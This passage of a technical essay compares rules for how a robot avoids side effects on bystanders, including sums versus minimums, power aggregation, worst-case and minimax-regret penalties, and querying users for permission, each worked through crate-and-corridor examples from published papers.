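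Counting Ana twice in a sum has the same effect as doubling her coefficient or the scale of her rewards, while counting her twice in a minimum has no effect. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that coefficients to correct for this may be hard to find.

Inside a minimum, though, raising Ana's coefficient can make the rule less likely to protect her. This happens when returns are positive, because a higher coefficient makes her look better off. When returns are negative, as in gridworlds where every step takes away 1, it makes her look worse off.

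One of their gridworlds shows how averages and minimums differ. Several agents enter at different places and want to play with a doll. The acting agent has to leave the doll somewhere when it finishes. When its reward included the others' average return, it left the doll close to most of them. When its reward included the lowest return, it shortened the walk for the agent furthest away. When it got no credit for improvements, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent.

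To see what a miscount does here, suppose three people come in through doors at 0, 2 and 10 metres along a corridor.

| Error in the count | Doll's place with the shortest total walk | Doll's place with the shortest longest walk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 m | 5 m |
| Person at 10 m counted three times | 10 m | 5 m |
| Phantom at 30 m | Anywhere from 2 to 10 m | 15 m |

The duplicates change the doll's position only under the sum, and the phantom does more harm under the minimum. The three real people walk 33 metres in total if the doll is at 15 metres, compared with 13 if it is at 5 metres.

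### What a distribution hides

The basic version of the method uses a single distribution over value functions. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the robot computes an average loss, however many people are affected. Suppose it gives equal probability to a value function that loses 8 if the crate blocks the corridor and to one that loses nothing. The average loss is 4, which is the right expected loss for one person whose goal is uncertain. If the two functions belong to two people, the total loss is 8, and if each describes half of a staff of 100, it is 400. The headcount can enter only through the caring coefficient, which the designer sets separately.

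The distribution may also contain a value function for a team and one for each of its members, which counts every member twice.

In another of their gridworlds, the acting agent collects a package from a locked mail room and then has to leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents may need the key later. Two of them can get into Room 1, four into Room 2, and all five into a common area further away. The acting agent left the key in Room 1 with a caring coefficient of 1, in Room 2 with a coefficient of 5, and in the common area with a coefficient of 25. These results would be the same for 500 agents with access in the same proportions.

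If the robot leaves out the fifth agent, perhaps someone who starts work next month, Room 2 serves everyone in the robot's model. No coefficient would then be large enough to make the robot carry the key to the common area.

### A phantom with no power

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that lies between a sum and a minimum:

P = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξ·Iₕ)

Iₕ is the power of person *h* in bits, and ξ > 0 sets how much more weight the formula gives to people with little power. With ξ = 1, someone who can bring about any of *k* outcomes for certain, and so has log₂ k bits, adds 1/k to the sum. As ξ grows, P divided by ξ approaches the power of the weakest person. As ξ approaches 0, P ranks outcomes by everyone's total power.

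They derive this form from a list of requirements. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P. Another is that adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged, so a phantom does little damage if the robot thinks the phantom is powerful. But a phantom is likely to look weak, because a coat stand mistaken for a person never opens a door, and an employee who is at home can't do anything in the building.

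Suppose two real people have 3 bits each, and the robot's model adds a phantom with 0 bits. The table shows the two rules of Alamdari and colleagues, applied to bits with all weights equal to 1, and P with ξ = 1.

| Rule | Gain from raising the phantom to 1 bit | Gain from raising both real people to 6 bits | The same gain without the phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Worst-off person | 1 | 0 | 3 |
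| P | 0.74 | 0.28 | 3 |

Under P, giving the phantom a choice between two outcomes (1 bit) counts for more than twice as much as giving each real person 64 outcomes instead of eight. Likewise, if the phantom already has that choice, the robot would cut both real people from eight outcomes to three rather than take it away.

If nothing the robot does can affect the phantom, P still ranks the robot's actions correctly, because the phantom adds the same amount to every action's sum. The worst-off rule gives every action the same score, so it can't rank them. Even under P, the phantom makes the robot less likely to pick the better action when the robot chooses partly at random, as Heitzig and Potham recommend. Their 2025 gridworld experiment set the parameter for how reliably the robot picks the better action to 5. At that setting, if only the next state matters and the remaining parameters are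 1, the robot is 32,768 times as likely to raise both people to 6 bits as to leave them at 3. With the phantom in its model, it is only 2.6 times as likely. The phantom would also make real losses look smaller in any comparison with the robot's own costs.

Counting someone twice does less damage under P than under a sum. With ξ = 1, counting Ana twice has the same effect as underestimating her power by one bit. Suppose she has 6 bits and Ben has 3, and the robot must take either 2 bits from her or all 3 from him. With a correct count, the robot takes them from Ana under all three rules. If it counts her twice, her loss under the sum becomes 4 bits, so the robot takes Ben's 3 instead and leaves him with no choice. Under the worst-off rule and P, it still takes the 2 bits from Ana. A duplicate can change the robot's decision under P when the two people have similar power.

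Rules that favour the worst-off are therefore the most vulnerable to phantom bystanders, while rules that add up everyone's options are more vulnerable to counting a bystander more than once. A designer who expects one of these errors more than the other can choose a rule on that basis, but the choice would then reflect the quality of the tracking software, not which rule is fairer.

### Losses that gains to others can't offset

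Heitzig and Potham chose such a strong preference for weak people because they wanted to protect a person's last choice. They prove that taking one person from 1 bit to 0 can't be made up for by raising *k* others from 1 bit each to any level, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

Before the change, these k + 1 people add (k + 1) · 2^(−ξ) to the sum, and under the condition that amount is at most 1. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits alone adds 1 and the others add a positive amount, so the sum is larger and P is lower.

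With ξ = 1, the condition holds only for k = 1. Gains to two others can outweigh the loss if each ends up with more than 2 bits. Protecting one person against gains to 1,000 others would take a ξ of about 10. A loss is easier to make up for when it isn't someone's last bit. According to Heitzig and Potham, if ξ = 1 and *n* is large, taking one option from somebody who has *n* can be offset by giving two more to another person with *n* options, or five more to a person with 2*n*.

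The guarantee holds only for the people in the robot's model, so a counting error can break it. Suppose Ana and Ben have 1 bit each and the robot counts Ben twice. Taking away Ana's last choice to give Ben 3 bits lowers the sum from 1.5 to 1.25, so the robot does it. With a correct count, the sum would have risen from 1 to 1.125. Counting a phantom person with 0 bits can also break the guarantee, which covers only cases where the others start with 1 bit. Raising the phantom above 1 bit outweighs Ana's loss. If the phantom starts with 1 bit, the guarantee protects it too, and if Ana also has 1 bit, no gain to her alone could justify removing the phantom's choice.

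Heitzig and Potham concede that this degree of aversion to inequality may seem extreme. They defend it with the idea that every individual has certain minimal rights.

### One key for two people

Even if the robot counts people correctly, it can get the total loss wrong by working out each person's options separately. Suppose a workshop has two keys, and Ana and Ben each need one for the whole morning. Having a key is worth 10 to each of them, and taking one would save the robot 1. Ana could still get the other key, and so could Ben, so the robot estimates both losses as 0 and takes a key. Now only one person can work, so the true loss is 10, and the excess is 9 after subtracting the 1 the robot saved.

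The robot can also overestimate the loss. If there was only one key, the robot puts the loss from taking it at 20, although Ana and Ben could never both have used it.

The mail-room gridworld counts options separately in this way. When the key is in the common area, all five agents count as able to collect a package, although only one can hold the key at a time. That is reasonable if everybody brings the key back. In the test where two agents worked at the same time and shared a factory key, the second agent followed a fixed policy that included returning it, so the acting agent's calculation allowed for taking turns.

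Heitzig and Potham's measure partly allows for rivalry, because it predicts how well Ana would do given what others might be doing. But it averages over all of Ben's possible goals. Suppose he has ten equally likely goals, only one of which requires the key, and that he and Ana each get it half the time when both want it. Ignoring delays, Ana's chance of getting the remaining key is then 0.95. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so when the robot takes the spare, the measure counts a loss of 0.5 for each of them, or 1 in total. If both do want a key, the real loss is 10.

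Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat other agents' actions as interference. Each agent sends a signal to its own future state, and what the others do adds noise. In the simplest case, with a single quantity to control, an agent's empowerment in bits is

½ · log₂(1 + S / (N + X))

where S is the strength of its own influence, N is the sensor noise and X is the interference. If S is 15 and N is 1, an agent has 2 bits when the others do nothing and 1 bit when they add an interference of 4. Two such agents would seem to have 4 bits between them if a robot ignored the interference, when they really have 2. Because each agent's best strategy changes the noise for the others, the method updates them in turn until none can gain by changing alone.

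Shah and colleagues tested this method on two simulated pendulums joined by a tendon and on a flock of 125 simulated agents. The pendulums cooperated when they had similar strength, but one came to dominate when their strengths differed. Most of this work concerns agents that increase their own empowerment, so it doesn't show how well the method would protect bystanders.

Another approach measures what everyone can do together. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) defines joint empowerment as the most information that all the agents' combined actions can carry about the next state. With two keys, there are four possible outcomes, because Ana and Ben can each have one or not, which gives 2 bits. With one key, there are three, because they can't both have it, which gives 1.58 bits. Removing the spare key therefore lowers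 joint empowerment by 0.42 bits, while the sum of their separate empowerments stays at 2 bits.

But joint empowerment doesn't show who holds the power. If the robot let Ana decide who gets each of the two keys, the four outcomes would still be possible and joint empowerment would stay at 2 bits, but Ben would have no empowerment.

### What counts as one bystander

Heitzig and Potham mention that a robot could keep track of both individuals and groups by working out the collective power of every possible group, including groups of one, and combining the results in P. Ten people form 1,023 groups, and one phantom raises the number to 2,047.

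Software agents raise a similar difficulty. Suppose Ben runs fifty copies of a scheduling program, each of which can only accept or decline meetings. If each copy counts as a bystander, adding up bystanders' options counts Ben's interests up to fifty extra times. Under the worst-off rule, the robot would attend to the programs first, since each has only 1 bit of choice. Counting the copies as part of Ben avoids both problems, but only if the robot knows they are his. Heitzig and Potham count only humans, while Alamdari and colleagues want their agent to consider other agents in general, and even processes such as waterways and the climate.

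People who have not yet arrived are hard to place in either scheme. If the AI leaves them out, it puts the mail-room key where the new employee can't reach it. Including them can give them too much weight, because Heitzig and Potham's measure discounts goals that take longer to reach. With a discount factor of 0.9 and their preferred ζ of 2, someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes in one step has about 2.9 bits, counting one additional goal already attained. Someone who needs ten steps has about 1 bit, and P gives that person nearly four times as much weight as the first.

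The formula also depends on the number of people, which a real robot would have to keep up to date. If a third person with 3 bits joins two others with 3 bits each, P falls from 2 to 1.42, although nobody has lost anything. A robot that maximised P could therefore score higher by keeping the third person out, whereas one that maximised the sum of bits would score higher by letting in as many people as possible.

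Questions of this kind belong to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham wrote that such issues, and the question of who counts as human, "might arise" in very large contexts. In their 2026 paper, they wrote that these issues are likely to arise there.

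## Penalties computed over the worst case or the greatest regret

A robot that doesn't trust any single model of the bystanders can keep several, called the model set, and look for a place for the crate that is acceptable under all of them. In one model Ana might want the tool store, and in another somebody might want the paint cupboard. The robot has to choose which models to include, but it doesn't need to assign them probabilities.

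### Three rules for choosing

Let M be the set of models and *m* a model in it. V_m(s) is the total value that bystanders can attain from state *s* under *m*. The total for action *a* is T_m(a) = c(a) + λL_m(a), where the loss L_m(a) is measured against the baseline as before.

Worst-case value ignores the baseline. For each action, the robot finds the model in which the bystanders end up worst, and it takes the action with the highest

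min over m of [λ · V_m(s_a)] − c(a)

Alamdari and colleagues offer the worst case as an alternative to averaging over value functions. The acting agent's final reward includes the lowest V(s′) among the value functions with a probability above 0, so a value function with a one-in-a-million probability counts as much as a likely one. In the preprint, they suggest that this may help avoid rare disastrous outcomes.

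Worst-case loss keeps the baseline. The robot takes the action with the lowest

max over m of T_m(a)

This differs from the baseline version of Alamdari and colleagues, which averages over the value functions.

Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available under the same model. The robot takes the action with the lowest

max over m of [T_m(a) − min over a′ of T_m(a′)]

For a single decision, the calculation is a small table with a row for each model and a column for each action. To use minimax regret, the robot subtracts the lowest number in each row from the rest of that row. It then finds the largest number in each column and picks the column where that number is smallest. With λ = 1, the crate example gives:

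| | Corridor | Cupboard spot | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if Ana wants the store | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Total if somebody wants the cupboard and nobody wants the store | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Largest total | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Largest regret | 7 | 11 | 4 |

The robot carries the crate to the yard under worst-case loss, minimax regret and worst-case value. Under worst-case value, the three places score 2, −1 and 6. If Ana is real and the painter isn't, the robot's choice has an excess true cost of 3. A robot that relied on the second model alone would have blocked Ana's way, with an excess of 7.

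In this example, if the true model is in the set, minimizing worst-case loss guarantees that the true total is at most 4, and minimax regret guarantees that the excess is at most 4.

### A hopeless case

Suppose the robot adds a third model, in which the only bystander is a visitor stuck in the lift. Her value is −10 wherever the crate goes, which is 20 less than the 10 that Ana or the painter would have in an undisturbed building. With the robot's own costs added, the totals for worst-case value are 20, 21 and 24.

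| Rule | Corridor | Cupboard spot | Yard | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value, as the largest shortfall from 10 plus the robot's own cost | 20 | 21 | 24 | Corridor |
| Worst-case loss | 8 | 11 | 4 | Yard |
| Minimax regret | 7 | 11 | 4 | Yard |

The visitor's value is the lowest in the set whatever the robot does. Under worst-case value, the effects on Ana and the painter therefore don't change the penalty, and the robot puts the crate in the easiest place. The visitor doesn't affect the other two rules, because the crate didn't put her in the lift and moving it elsewhere wouldn't get her out.

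Worst-case loss has the same weakness when the robot can't avoid causing a harm. Suppose that in one model the noise of the delivery ruins a recording session upstairs, a loss of 20 wherever the crate ends up. The largest totals are then 20, 21 and 24 again, and the robot blocks the corridor. Under minimax regret it still chooses the yard, because the recording would have been ruined wherever the crate went.

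Under minimax regret, an action the robot doesn't take can change its choice between two others. Suppose the yard is further away and costs 6. The largest regrets are 7 for the corridor, 11 for the cupboard spot and 6 for the yard, so the robot goes to the yard. Now suppose a parked bicycle fills the cupboard spot. If Ana is real, the yard is the best place left and blocking the corridor is only 2 worse, so the corridor's largest regret falls to 2. The yard's is still 6, because the trip is wasted if she isn't real. The robot now blocks the corridor, although the corridor and the yard haven't changed. If it minimized worst-case loss instead, it would choose the yard both times.

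None of the rules helps if the true model is missing from the set. Without the first model, the set contains only the painter and the visitor in the lift, and all three rules choose the corridor, with an excess of 7. The robot calculates a largest regret of 0 for the corridor, so it has no sign that anything is wrong.

### Maximin and regret in experiments

Alamdari and colleagues tried the worst-case reward in their doll gridworld, where it favoured the agent with the longest walk. The set contained one correct value function per agent, so the worst case was the value function of the worst-off agent. The experiment doesn't test how the rule handles several guesses about the same agent.

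Their formula also has the problem of the hopeless case. Suppose another agent could never reach the doll and kept losing 1 per step. Its value would be unboundedly low wherever the doll was, so the acting agent would gain nothing by leaving the doll in one place rather than another.

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) considered a computer that has only bounds on a user's reward function, and compared choosing policies by worst-case value (maximin) with choosing them by minimax regret. They argue that maximin leads to conservative policies because it optimizes for the worst possible reward function, even one under which no policy does well. A policy has regret only where another policy would have done better.

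The experiment used 20 random decision problems with ten states and five actions each, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. The program asked a simulated user yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reward was above a certain number, and computed a new policy after each answer. Both rules were tested with two ways of choosing the question. One halved the widest remaining interval, and the other favoured rewards that mattered to the current solution.

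The regret policies came much closer to the true optimum than the maximin policies. With the second way of choosing questions, the regret rule found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a near-optimal one after fewer than 50. Except at the very beginning, it also did better than maximin on worst-case value, which is what maximin maximises. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to its more informative questions, so the result depends on the questions as well as the rule.

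When the regret reached zero, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. In a larger problem, sharing computing resources between two servers, queries covered only 12% of the rewards under the regret rule, compared with just over 68% under maximin. Most of the uncertainty didn't affect the decision. Likewise, a crate robot could keep a hundred models that differ only in what Ana does on the roof and make the same choice as it would with just one of them.

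### Decisions that take many steps

The crate table has only three columns, but a robot planning a long sequence of actions has far too many possible policies to list. Regan and Boutilier solve this problem as a game against an adversary. Their program starts with a few reward functions and finds the policy whose greatest regret over them is smallest. It then searches the whole set for the reward function and rival policy that give this policy its greatest regret. If that regret is higher than the program had calculated, it adds the pair to its list and repeats both steps. Otherwise it stops.

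The search is the slow part because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, so the exact method was feasible only for small problems. A simplified version was much faster, and its error in the minimax regret was well under 10% on average. Maximin needed much less computation than either, because it requires only a pair of linear programs.

Researchers often simplify such problems by assuming independence, meaning that the adversary may pick a different model at every step. The computer can then work backwards one step at a time. But the assumption adds cases that can't happen. Suppose the robot must put down one crate on each of two identical floors, and the yard costs 6 per crate. The same firm occupies both floors, and its staff need either the tool stores or the cupboards.

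| Plan for the two crates | Both floors need the stores | Both floors need the cupboards | Worst case with one model throughout | Worst case if the model can change between floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the yard | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One in a corridor, one in front of a cupboard | 9 | 11 | 11 | 19 |

If the same model applies throughout, the robot should split the crates. If the model is chosen independently for each floor, the robot must also prepare for a firm that needs the store on the first floor and the cupboard on the second, so it takes both crates to the yard.

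Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, compromise by making the adversary keep the same model for *n* steps at a time. With *n* = 1, the adversary's choices are fully independent, and as *n* grows, the adversary comes closer to using a single model throughout. Multiplying *n* by any whole number never raises the greatest regret that the method calculates, but the computing time for each block of *n* steps grows exponentially with the number of states reachable within it.

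They tested this on simulated medical treatment, on a rescue robot that didn't know exactly where swamps and obstacles were, and on an underwater glider that didn't know at what time of day it would travel. The glider's 12 models were real forecasts of currents in the Norwegian Sea, one for each hour. The other two problems used 15 models each. The greatest regret fell substantially as *n* increased. The method generally did better than the others tested, including ordinary worst-case planning, averaging the models, and an approximation of regret that takes less computation. The exception was an exact search for the best fixed policy, which also performed well but found no solution to the medical problem within ten minutes.

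In the medical and rescue problems, the policies also did well on 100 new models from the same generator, which suggests that a small sample can represent a large set. The gaps between methods were narrower in the glider test. None of the three problems involves bystanders, and a new sample can't include a kind of person the generator never produces.

The paper also claimed that the method was exact for independent models, but a later correction withdrew that claim. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter's thesis (2023), explains the mistake. The method compares each step with the best future under that step's model, but an independent adversary can switch models afterwards. Even calculating the greatest regret of a given policy is NP-hard for independent models, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. The experiments used dependent models,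 so the error doesn't affect them.

### When every action harms somebody

A larger set of models gives more protection only up to a point. If the yard again costs 4 and the set also includes a model in which a driver needs the yard for deliveries, worth 10 to her, the largest totals are 8 for the corridor, 11 for the cupboard spot and 14 for the yard. All three rules then choose the corridor, at an excess of 7, so protecting a driver who doesn't exist harms Ana as much as leaving Ana out would have.

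If the robot can also stand still and hold the crate, which loses 5 in work and harms no one, it does that instead and never delivers the crate. The excess is then 4.

If the set of models grows further, until every action, including standing still, causes a loss of 10 in some model, the largest totals are 10, 11, 14 and 15. The worst-case loss is then the same for every action, so only the robot's own costs distinguish them, and the robot blocks the corridor as it would with no penalty. Minimax regret gives the same result if each harm can be avoided by acting differently.

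Robots that move through crowds have a well-known version of this problem. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes planners that classify every path forward as unsafe when a crowd is complex enough, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. The usual remedy was to predict each pedestrian's path more accurately, or to limit how fast the uncertainty about those paths could grow. Trautman and Krause argue that the uncertainty has little to do with the problem. When people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that perfectly predicted where each would go without the robot would still find no gap, even though in practice people make room for one another.

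Their remedy is to predict the paths of the robot and the pedestrians together, giving a low probability to combinations in which they come too close to each other. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, the planned paths were about as good as those of the real pedestrians, or better. But the people in a recording can't react to a robot, so this didn't test whether they would make room for one.

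With a worst-case penalty, the remedy works only if the new model replaces the old one. Suppose the robot meets Ana while carrying its crate along the corridor. The robot loses 2 by waiting. If it keeps going, Ana loses 0.2 by stepping aside, or 20 if she keeps walking and they collide. A robot with both models in its set waits, because adding a model can never lower the largest loss. To get the robot moving, the designer has to delete the model in which she keeps walking. That is reasonable for most people but dangerous for Ben if he has no space to turn his wheelchair. It also shifts the inconvenience to bystanders, whom the robot now relies on to get out of its way.

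A robot that learns by trial and error can also get stuck because, in the sequential methods of Alamdari and colleagues, the reward for other people's future arrives only when the robot finishes. If it expects a bad score, it may prefer never to finish. They prove that this doesn't happen when the reward uses the average over value functions, provided that every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting, and finishing is possible. The same argument applies to the worst case as long as the lowest value is finite.

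### Choosing the set

The set has to be wide enough to include the truth and narrow enough that the robot can still act. Regan and Boutilier mention that it can come from bounds given by the user or an expert, answers to questions, or observed behaviour. Rigter and colleagues sample models to try to cover the possibilities.

A set containing only the extreme models of a person can miss her largest possible loss. For example, the robot might have one model in which Ana plans perfectly and another in which she is hopeless at planning. In the version of the example with a code lock on the tool store, her loss from a blocked corridor is 0.5 under the first model, because she would take the detour, and 0 under the second, because she can't remember the code and wouldn't get in anyway. The real Ana remembers the code but doesn't know the detour, so she loses 8. Her ability lies between the extremes,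 but her loss is far above both estimates. The robot's largest total for the corridor is only 0.5, so it blocks the corridor.

Combining every possible assumption avoids this gap but produces a very large set of models. Three guesses about who is present, four about what they can do, five about how they plan and ten about what they want give 600 combinations. Many of these will be implausible, like the firm that needs different things on each floor, and each one may rule out a useful action. Asking people questions can shrink the set.

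### Different scales in different models

The rules compare numbers from different models, so the models need a common scale. Adding a constant to all of a person's values doesn't affect worst-case loss or minimax regret, because the constant cancels out, but it does affect worst-case value. For example, subtracting 20 from every value in the painter's model would make the painter the worst case everywhere, and the robot would ignore Ana.

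Multiplying the values can change the robot's choice under all three rules. With the first two models in the set and the yard counted as a loss of 4, the worst-case rule protects the corridor only if the model puts Ana's loss above 4. A robot with the single correct model needs only a loss above 1, because it can use the cupboard spot. The cautious set therefore makes the robot more sensitive to an understated loss. Suppose the robot infers Ana's loss from her behaviour with a β four times too high, and gets 2 instead of 8. The single-model robot still leaves the corridor clear, but the robot that also models a painter who doesn't exist compares 2 for the corridor, 11 for the cupboard spot and 4 for the yard, and blocks the corridor.

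Caring coefficients that correct for scale are hard to find, so a designer might instead rescale every model so that its greatest possible loss is 10. But then losing access to a defibrillator would count the same as losing access to old paint.

### Rules that use probabilities

As Rigter notes, worst-case planning can lower performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in one highly unlikely case. Softer rules reduce this loss, but they need a probability for each model and give weaker guarantees.

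A quantile rule ignores a fixed share of the worst outcomes, however bad they are. Suppose Ana's model has a probability of 95% and the painter's has 5%. For each place, the robot finds the total loss that the place stays within at least 90% of the time. These totals are 8, 1 and 4, so the robot correctly picks the cupboard spot. But suppose instead there is a 5% chance that Ana needs the corridor to reach a defibrillator, at a loss of 8,000 if it is blocked, and otherwise nobody needs anything. The corridor's total at the same threshold is then 0, so the robot blocks it, although the expected loss is 400. Regan and Boutilier say an existing percentile method is somewhat less pessimistic than maximin but gives no bound on performance.

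Conditional value at risk, which Rigter uses for problems with known or estimated probabilities, averages the worst outcomes instead of ignoring them. Over the worst 10% of outcomes, the corridor's total in the defibrillator case averages 4,000, so the robot keeps the corridor clear. In the first case, the averages are 8 for the corridor, 6 for the cupboard spot and 4 for the yard, so the robot goes to the yard to protect a painter whose probability is only 5%.

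Weighted regret multiplies each regret by the probability of its model before taking the largest. If only Ana's model and the painter's are possible, the robot uses the cupboard spot when the painter's probability is below about 0.21, and the yard when it is somewhat higher. A robot that minimises the average total switches at 0.3, so weighted regret is a little more cautious. If the largest weighted regret is δ and the true model has probability *w*, the excess is at most δ/*w*. For a model with a probability of 1%, the bound is 100δ, so the guarantee is weakest for people whose models are improbable, whom a worst-case rule is meant to protect.

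Weighted regret also depends on how finely the designer divides the models. Suppose Ana's model has a probability of 80% and the painter's 20%. The robot puts the crate in front of the cupboard and leaves the corridor clear for Ana. Suppose the designer then splits Ana's model into ten versions with slightly different walking speeds, each with a probability of 8%. The largest weighted regret for the corridor falls from 5.6 to about 0.56, below the 2.2 for the cupboard spot and the 0.8 for the yard. The robot now blocks the corridor, although it is still 80% sure that Ana uses it.

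## Asking, waiting and doing nothing

A worst-case robot that doesn't know whether Ana or a painter is real carries its crate to the yard, for a total of 4. If somebody told it which was real, it would use the cupboard spot in one case and the corridor in the other, for a total of at most 1. A correct answer is therefore worth up to 3 to the robot.

### Changing only what the user permits

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that changes only what it knows its user permits. The robot represents the world as a set of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. It knows that it may change some features and not others, and it treats the rest as off limits until the user says otherwise. If it already has a permitted way to do its task, it can ask one question about up to *k* features to look for a better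 way.

It chooses the question by minimax regret. Let C be the set of unknown features that the user would in fact permit, and let U(q, C) be the value of the best plan after question *q*. That plan may change only features already known to be free and features that are in both *q* and C. The regret of a question is

R(q) = max over q′ and C of [U(q′, C) − U(q, C)]

and the robot asks the question with the smallest R. The comparison is with the best other question of the same size, not with knowing everything.

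Suppose the crate robot has permission to use the yard and may ask about one other place. If it asks about the corridor, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have permitted the cupboard spot. The robot then uses the yard at 4 when it could have used the cupboard spot at 1, a regret of 3. If it asks about the cupboard spot, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have permitted the corridor, a regret of 4. To minimize its worst-case regret, the robot asks about the corridor. The user refuses because of Ana, and the robot ends up in the yard, with an excess of 3. A robot that thought it 90% likely that the corridor was locked and the cupboard spot free would have asked about the cupboard spot, because that question has an expected saving of 2.7, compared with 0.4 for the corridor.

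To avoid comparing every possible question, Zhang and colleagues first work out which features matter. In their example, an agent has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route crosses a carpet. Their program first finds the best plan on the assumption that the agent may change any feature it is unsure about. This plan dirties the carpet, so the program then rules out changing the carpet and finds the next plan, which moves a box and opens a door. It continues until no new features turn up. Only the carpet, one door and two boxes are worth asking about, and the program could skip 11 of the 16 combinations of these four.

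Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random 6×6 boards with ten carpets each. The agent could always reach the switch without touching a carpet, but crossing carpets made the trip easier. The method found the question with the smallest worst-case regret every time, much faster than an exhaustive search. A greedy method was quicker still and often did as well when the question covered only a few carpets. The difference in regret between the two methods was largest when all ten carpets mattered and the question covered four. In a small example from the team's slides, a poorly chosen question had a worst-case regret of 10, compared with 1 for the best question.

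A badly chosen question can't make this robot less safe, because it still changes only what the user has permitted.

### When no permitted plan exists

The 2018 method needs a safe plan to start from. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) cover the case where the robot starts without one. Standing still would change nothing, but they rule it out because the robot would never reach its goal. The robot starts with a probability that the user would permit each change, and asks one question at a time until it has a safe plan or can prove that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user.

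The best first question depends on how likely the user is to give each answer. Suppose every delivery route crosses the garden and then either the hall or the lobby. With the figures from Zhang and colleagues' example, the user would permit the garden with probability 50% and each of the others with probability 60%. Starting with the garden takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out every route. Starting with the hall, which the user is more likely to permit, takes 2.24. If the probabilities are instead 90% for the garden and 10% for each of the others, the robot should start with the hall. The user will usually refuse both the hall and the lobby, which rules out every route, so the robot asks 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 if it started with the garden.

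Finding the exact best order took about 41 seconds per question on boards with 14 carpets. In tests with 200 random boards per setting, two approximate methods came close to the optimum in far less time.

### Who answers, and about what

This robot treats unknown features as locked by default, so it protects some people it has never detected. It asks before blocking the corridor even if its model doesn't include Ana. But the user answers for her, and may not know that she goes that way. Suppose the robot can ask about both places and the user wrongly permits the corridor with probability *w*. The expected excess is then 7*w*, which is lower than the yard's excess of 3 if *w* is below 43%. If Ana needed the corridor to reach a defibrillator, and blocking it caused a loss of 8,000, *w* would have to be below about 1 in 2,700.

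The robot could ask Ana herself, but only if it has detected her. It can't yet ask someone who starts work next month. Zhang and colleagues leave the case of several users for future work.

Their method also assumes that the robot learns nothing about one feature from permission for another. Suppose the robot asks whether it may take each of two workshop keys, and the user says yes both times, thinking the other key will stay. The robot takes both, and Ana and Ben lose 10 each.

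In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein object that an agent can ask about side effects only if it already knows it might cause them. If the crate robot's model has no feature for the tools in the store, the robot never asks whether it may throw them out. They also object that the agent stops work when it can't avoid side effects, even if people would rather it reduced them and carried on.

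They propose two alternatives for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. An agent can learn a penalty from people's approvals, corrections or demonstrations, but only if its description of the world is detailed enough to represent what went wrong. Some of this feedback would come only after Ana had found the corridor blocked. Alternatively, a person can rearrange the surroundings, for example by moving the tools to a room with two entrances. The agent then doesn't have to learn anything, but the person has to predict its behaviour from a sample of its planned routes.

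### Asking for confirmation

A robot can also ask the person who gave an order whether she meant it. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and picks the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The robot commits to acting after one order and k − 1 confirmations. If any answer disagrees with the order, the process starts again. The person's discounted chance of getting what she wants is

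γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

The top is the chance that all *k* answers are right, discounted for the time they take. The bottom accounts for starting again when the answers disagree. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Mistake rate ε | Obey at once | Confirm once | Confirm twice | Best number of confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 1 |
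| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.856 | 2 |
| 48% | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.499 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.445 | 0 |

In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, the robot asks for confirmation twice instead of once when the person's mistake rate is 10%. The number of confirmations first rises with the mistake rate, then falls because a person who makes many mistakes often fails to confirm a correct order and has to start again. At a 50% mistake rate, the person's answers carry no information, so asking only causes delay.

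Confirmation catches independent slips. If the person repeats the same mistake every time, one confirmation lowers her chance from 0.891 to 0.882. A user who wrongly believes that nobody uses the corridor will order the robot to block it and then confirm the order, and Ana has no part in the exchange.

### Noticing that the model doesn't fit

The robot may be able to tell from people's behaviour that its model is wrong. The parameter β can serve as a measure of the robot's confidence. The robot gives a probability to each combination of a goal and a value of β, instead of fixing β, and updates these probabilities after every action. High values of β become more probable if the person's actions make sense for one of the listed goals, and low values do if the actions make sense for none of them.

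Suppose Ana stands on a straight line between the tool store and the kitchen, the only goals on the robot's list, and can step in any of four directions. The robot starts with a 90% probability that β is 2 and a 10% probability that β is 0, which would mean she moves at random. Ana steps sideways, towards a window seat that isn't on the list. This would add two steps to her route to either listed goal, so the move has a probability of 1.7% if β is 2 and 25% if β is 0. The probability that β is 0 rises to 62% after this step and to 98% after a second sideways step.

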